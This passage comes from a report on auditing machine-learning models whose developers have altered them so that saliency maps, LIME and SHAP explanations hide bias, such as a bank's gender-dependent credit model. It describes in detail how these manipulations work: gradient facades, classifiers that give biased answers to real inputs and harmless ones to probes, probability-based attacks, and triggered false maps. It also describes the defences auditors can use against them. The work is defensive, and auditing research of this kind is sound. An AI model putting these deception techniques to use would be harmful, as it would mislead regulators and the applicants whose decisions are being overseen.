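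The Act originally set most of these duties to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. This delays Article 15. Whether it also delays Article 86 is less clear, because that article applies only to high-risk systems but is in a different chapter of the Act.

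## What an auditor can do about a manipulated model

Suppose the regulator in the income story has confirmed that the file she is examining is the model in use. She still doesn't know whether the developer altered it before handing it over, and she has no original to compare it with. But she can run the model on any input, and read and change its weights. Researchers have proposed defences that use each of these options.

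### Keeping only the slopes along the data

Tampering that leaves a model's outputs unchanged for all realistic inputs must also leave its slopes along the data manifold unchanged. Anders and colleagues used this limit to develop a defence called tangent-space projection, which removes the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. For a model F and input x, the projected map is P∇F(x), where P keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along the data near x.

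In the bank example, where every real applicant pays 40 percent of their income in tax, the part to delete points along n = (0, 0.4, −1). For a gradient w over gender, income and tax, the projection is

Pw = w − (w·n / n·n)·n

where n·n is 1.16. The two models then have the same map:

| | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient w | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.9, 400.1, −1000) |
| w·n | 0.04 | 1160.04 |
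| w·n / n·n | 0.034 | 1000.034 |
| Projected map | (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) | (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) |

Gender makes up 88 percent of both projected maps, compared with less than 0.1 percent of the altered model's raw gradient. Some of income's score has moved to tax in both maps, because income and tax always change together for real applicants.

The bank's tax rule gives P exactly, but for images Anders and colleagues had to estimate it. For each picture of a digit or a piece of clothing, they found similar pictures in the training set (200 of them in the clothing experiment) and fitted a flat surface with 30 dimensions to them. This method failed for the CIFAR-10 photographs, whose nearest neighbours are entirely different photographs, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. The directions in which the rebuilt image changes most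 as the code changes approximate the directions of the data. This took about 48 hours on four Tesla P100 graphics cards, and they describe the task as computationally demanding and challenging for datasets such as ImageNet.

For the networks whose ordinary maps showed a "42", the projected maps looked much like those of the original networks, and both were less noisy than ordinary gradient maps. Anders and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knows about the defence by retraining networks to falsify the projected maps themselves. With the same penalty weight as before (γ = 4), the projected maps resisted manipulation much better than ordinary maps had. The same was true with γ = 9. An attacker who accepts a greater loss of accuracy could use a larger weight, and tests at two weights don't show at what point the defence would fail.

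The guarantee behind the projection also requires the two models' outputs to be exactly equal. If the bank adds 0.01·sin(1000 × income) to the logit, decisions hardly change, but the logit's slope along the data changes by up to about 10. For some applicants, gender's share of the projected map then falls to about 7 percent. Averaging the maps of applicants with slightly different incomes should cancel most of the added slope.

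Projection doesn't remove a shift common to all logits either, because such a shift changes the logits of real inputs too. An auditor should therefore project the gradient of a probability or of the difference between two logits.

Estimating P from nearest neighbours would go wrong on the bank's data. Gender takes the values −1 and 1, so a man and a woman are always at least 2 apart, while two women are at most 1.08 apart. If the dataset has enough women, a woman's nearest neighbours are all women. Gender doesn't vary among them, so the projection would remove gender from her map. Anders and colleagues avoided this problem because they knew the tax rule. An auditor who has to estimate P for tabular data should treat columns with few distinct values separately.

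### Changing the input and watching the output

The regulator can also measure the effect of gender without a saliency map. If she changes only the gender of the woman with an income of 0.5, the logit rises by 1.8, from −0.85 to 0.95, in both the original and the altered model. The bank can't hide this without changing its decisions, because a man with that income is a realistic applicant. The test also works on a more flexible model whose output is flat around both values of gender, where the gradient and its projection would both be zero.

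Other changes can reveal the manipulation itself. The table shows how much the logit moves. The last column is for the version of the bank's model that hides the tax relation in a small, steep wave.

| Change to the record | Original model | Altered model | Altered model with wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman to man | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Income + 1, tax + 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Income + 1, tax unchanged | 0.1 | 400.1 | 0.09 to 0.11 |

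One unit is the full range of incomes, but a rise of 0.01 units would be enough, since it moves the original model's logit by 0.001 and the altered model's by 4. A large change in the logit on an impossible record doesn't prove tampering, because honest training doesn't determine how a model treats such records. The wave version passes this test but still fails the gender test, which is the one that matters to applicants.

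Switching one column measures only the direct effect of that column. A model can also infer gender from part-time work or a job title, and the switch leaves those unchanged. Popoola and Sheppard describe a stricter standard, counterfactual fairness, under which a decision must stay the same when the person's gender changes along with everything that depends on it. To apply it, the auditor has to assume what depends on gender, because she can't learn that from the data alone. She can avoid invented records by comparing the decisions that real men and women received, but that doesn't show which columns caused the difference.

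In text, the equivalent test is to swap "he" and "she", along with other gendered words, and count how often the prediction changes. Wang and colleagues didn't try this on their biography classifier. Their facade should make little difference to the result, because its own predictions are almost uniform. The auditor has to choose the words herself, since the facade also misleads HotFlip. If she doesn't know what to look for, she can delete each word in turn, which takes 70 extra queries for a biography of 70 words. But she may miss repeated evidence, because if "he" occurs three times, deleting one may change nothing.

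Images are harder to test than tabular data because they have no column for the background or a person's gender. An auditor can cover one small square at a time with grey, which takes 196 queries for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and squares of 16 by 16. Real photographs don't normally contain such squares, though, so the model may react to the square itself and not to the loss of what it covers. Photographs that differ in only one respect, such as the same object in front of two backgrounds, make a fairer test but take more work to collect. It is therefore much easier to check a specific suspicion about an image classifier than to search for an unknown bias.

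An auditor who doesn't have the original model can still use Heo and colleagues' test, which alters pixels in order of saliency. A map is suspect if altering its top features affects the model's output no more than altering random ones. The changes have to be realistic, because the bank's false map passes if the auditor changes income or tax alone, and fails if she always changes the two together.

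### Explanation methods that don't use gradients

Wang and colleagues recommend using several explanation methods that differ as much as possible. They expect their facade to have no effect on LIME, which uses a model's predictions for altered copies of an input, or on SHAP, which also needs only predictions. They note that, in this case, methods that use less information about the model are more robust.

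SHAP compares the predictions a model makes when it knows different sets of features. Let v(S) be the average output when only the features in S are known. With two features, the score of the first is

φ₁ = ½·[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½·[v(1, 2) − v(2)]

which is the average change from adding it first and adding it second. To estimate v, the software commonly fills in the unknown features with values from other people's records, so it also queries the model with invented inputs.

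Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed how a model can exploit such queries. They build a model e from a biased classifier f and a harmless one, ψ:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

The model gives real people the biased decision but sends most of the altered copies to the harmless classifier ψ, so the explanation mainly describes ψ. The bank could do this easily. If LIME changes an applicant's income to 0.7 but leaves her tax at 0.2, the tax no longer matches the income, and the model can switch to a formula that ignores gender. Slack and colleagues tested the method on several real datasets, including COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants. Both LIME and SHAP produced innocuous explanations for extremely racist classifiers.

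This deception and the facade have opposite weaknesses. Close to a real record, e equals f, so a gradient map would still show the bias. Switching only a bank applicant's gender leaves her income and tax consistent, so the model would classify the new record as real and the difference of 1.8 would show in its output. But in data where many columns depend on gender, the model might classify the switched record as artificial.

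*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023) presents KNN-CAD, a method for detecting models that hide features from LIME and SHAP. On several real datasets, it identified such models and exposed the hidden features. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tests AXE, a score for the quality of explanations. In a replica of the attack by Slack and colleagues, AXE always ranked manipulated explanations below those that identified the feature the model actually used. An auditor could use such a score to choose between conflicting explanations, though this test did not include false gradient maps.

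*Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) shows that a model can also mislead LIME through its probabilities. The attack, called Makrut, exploits the difference between the classes a model chooses (hard labels) and the probabilities behind them (soft labels). For example, a model could vary the probability of approval between 51 and 99 percent without changing any decision. If LIME uses these probabilities, a forger can make them depend on whatever he wants the explanation to show. Makrut can make a model's explanations uninformative, hide an unfair model's decisive features, or produce a chosen explanation when a trigger is present. Attestation would not prevent the attack, because it works even when the answers verifiably come from the model in question.

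Running LIME on labels instead of probabilities would close this gap, but LIME would often get little information, because most small changes to an input don't change the label. The gender test has the advantage that the auditor can count changed decisions and ignore the probabilities.

Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, studied six attack procedures against SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients in cybersecurity applications. Avoiding gradients therefore doesn't protect an auditor by itself. Whether one model can deceive every method an auditor might use is a harder question. Noppel and colleagues trained a network that misled three methods at once, but all three use the network's internals. Wang and colleagues say it's unclear whether a forger could combine their approach with that of Slack and colleagues.

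Some researchers average several maps instead of comparing them. Noppel and Wressnegger consider such ensembles more robust, because an attack on one method usually doesn't transfer to others outside its family. However, averaging hides disagreement that could indicate tampering. Methods also disagree without any manipulation, as the example with the two investments showed, so the auditor should follow up a disagreement by testing the model's behaviour.

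### Retraining or pruning the suspect model

An auditor could try to remove the manipulation by fine-tuning the model on clean data, pruning it (removing some of its units or connections), or distilling it (training a new network to imitate its outputs). Wang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning and distillation as possible defences but point out that both change the model. If the saliency map also changes, the auditor can't tell whether the original map was false or the defence caused the change.

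The auditor could partly answer this objection by applying the same treatment to several honestly trained models. If their saliency maps barely change while the suspect model's map changes completely, tampering becomes more likely. But she would need comparable models she trusts, and no published test shows how well this comparison would separate honestly trained models from manipulated ones.

Fine-tuning may also leave the manipulation in place. In the bank's logistic regression, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights is

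(p − y)·x

where p is the predicted probability and y is the correct answer, 0 or 1. Since n·x = 0 for every real applicant, no training step ever changes the weights in the direction n. The bank's false weights therefore survive any amount of plain fine-tuning on real records. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would remove them. If it shrinks them by 0.1 percent per step, the multiple of 1,000 that the bank added falls below 0.05 after 10,000 steps, while the training data keep restoring the weights that affect real decisions.

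Distillation avoids this problem because the new network learns only from the old one's outputs. If the auditor trains it on real inputs to match the old network's probabilities, nothing in the training pushes it to copy false gradients that point away from the data or a shift common to all logits. However, its saliency map explains the new network rather than the one being audited. The networks that Park and colleagues distilled from an untampered network also had maps noticeably different from the original's, so a difference alone is weak evidence of tampering.

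Pruning might expose a facade, whose units strongly affect the gradient but barely affect the predictions. An auditor who removes the units with the least effect on the output could remove much of the facade early. This is untested, and a forger could respond by making the facade's units contribute to the predictions. Noppel and Wressnegger expect fine-pruning, which alternates between pruning and fine-tuning, to remove hidden triggers that falsify explanations, but they say its effect on manipulations that preserve the predictions is unclear.

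### Replacing the normalisation layers

Kadir and colleagues developed a defence against Noppel and colleagues' trigger attacks. The defence needs no further training and concerns batch normalisation, a common layer in convolutional networks. For each channel, this layer subtracts an average and divides by a standard deviation, both saved during training. It then multiplies the result by a learned number γ and adds another, β.

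In a layer-by-layer comparison of 36 attacked networks with their originals, the attack changed the other weights less when training could also adjust γ and β, which suggests that γ and β had absorbed part of the attack. The defence therefore removes γ and β from each batch-normalization layer and computes the mean and standard deviation from the images the layer is currently processing. The table shows results for images with the trigger, before and after this replacement. Map error is the mean squared difference from the unattacked network's map.

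| Images | Attack | Map | Attack success (%) | Accuracy (%) | Map error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Distraction | Plain gradient | 100 → 4 | 10 → 75 | 0.21 → 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Distraction | Grad-CAM | 100 → 1 | 10 → 84 | 0.35 → 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Full disguise | Plain gradient | 100 → 3 | 10 → 41 | 0.01 → 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Full disguise | Grad-CAM | 100 → 0 | 10 → 83 | 0.02 → 0.03 |
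| Traffic signs | Distraction | Plain gradient | 100 → 0 | 5 → 95 | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Traffic signs | Distraction | Grad-CAM | 100 → 0 | 5 → 95 | 0.37 → 0.02 |
| Traffic signs | Full disguise | Plain gradient | 100 → 57 | 4 → 25 | 0.01 → 0.03 |
| Traffic signs | Full disguise | Grad-CAM | 100 → 0 | 6 → 95 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The defence works very well against attacks on Grad-CAM but less reliably against attacks on plain gradients. On traffic signs, more than half of the full-disguise attacks on plain gradients still succeed. When the attack only installed a fixed false map and did not change the labels, the defence reduced accuracy on traffic signs with the trigger from 80 to 10 percent for the plain gradient version. Kadir and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the instability of plain gradients.

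All three attacks still succeeded against networks trained with a smooth function in place of ReLU, a defence that earlier research had proposed.

An attacker who knew about the new defence could plan for it. Kadir and colleagues show that the attacks also work on networks without batch normalisation, where the defence has nothing to replace, and they leave defending such networks to future work. Most transformers use layer normalisation instead, so the method doesn't carry over to them directly. An attacker could also use the replacement layers during training, but Kadir and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test the defence on models whose maps are false for ordinary inputs, so it offers little to the regulator in the income story.

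### Checks that a false map can pass

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed the sanity check that Grad-CAM passed, which randomises some or all of a network's weights. If the saliency map stays the same, the method can't be explaining what the network has learned. An edge detector fails, for example, because it draws the outlines in a photograph without using the network.

The test is useful for choosing a method, but it doesn't detect a manipulated model. If an auditor replaces the bank's altered weights with the random weights (−0.3, 0.7, 0.2), the gradient map changes from (0.9, 400.1, −1000) to (−0.3, 0.7, 0.2), so the plain gradient passes, as it does with the original model. The test could at most expose software that displays a stored picture instead of computing the map from the model.

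Proofs that a map is stable have a similar limitation. Noppel and Wressnegger describe how to calculate the largest region around an input in which a ReLU network stays on one linear piece. Within that region, altering the input cannot change the gradient map. But the bank's altered logit is linear everywhere, so its gradient map is the same for every possible applicant. The map would therefore receive the strongest possible guarantee even though it hides the role of gender.

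An auditor can also read the weights, but Wang and colleagues think it is difficult to detect their facade from them once a forger has disguised the merged weights. A few manipulations leave recognisable traces, such as a large average row in the last layer, but an auditor has to know what to look for.

### How far detection can go

Popoola and Sheppard claim that explanations computed for a finished model can never certify that it reasons fairly. Anders and colleagues proved that false maps are possible for three particular methods, and they also proposed a defence. Popoola and Sheppard overstate this result when they cite it as proof that no method of this kind can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. Their claim is better supported by the argument about counterfactual fairness. Whether gender affects a decision depends on what would have happened to the same person with a different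 gender, which no dataset records. An auditor can still establish narrower facts, such as the effect of switching the gender column.

Auditors have another partial test when a company explains its decisions with a simpler substitute model. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes earlier research that compares how well the substitute matches the real model in different groups. If the substitute agrees with the real model for 95 percent of men but only 80 percent of women, the company may have chosen it to hide something. But any imperfect substitute will match some groups better than others, and the paper reports that nobody can completely rule out fairwashing in general.

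Newer defences mostly address attackers other than the developer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) proposes explanation-aware adversarial training, which makes a network's saliency maps more resistant to small changes in the input. This helps against an outsider who alters the data, but not against a dishonest developer, who runs the training and can leave the defence out. A brief search found no defence from 2025 or 2026 designed for gradient maps from a model whose developer had altered the weights, and no test of tangent-space projection on a large language model.
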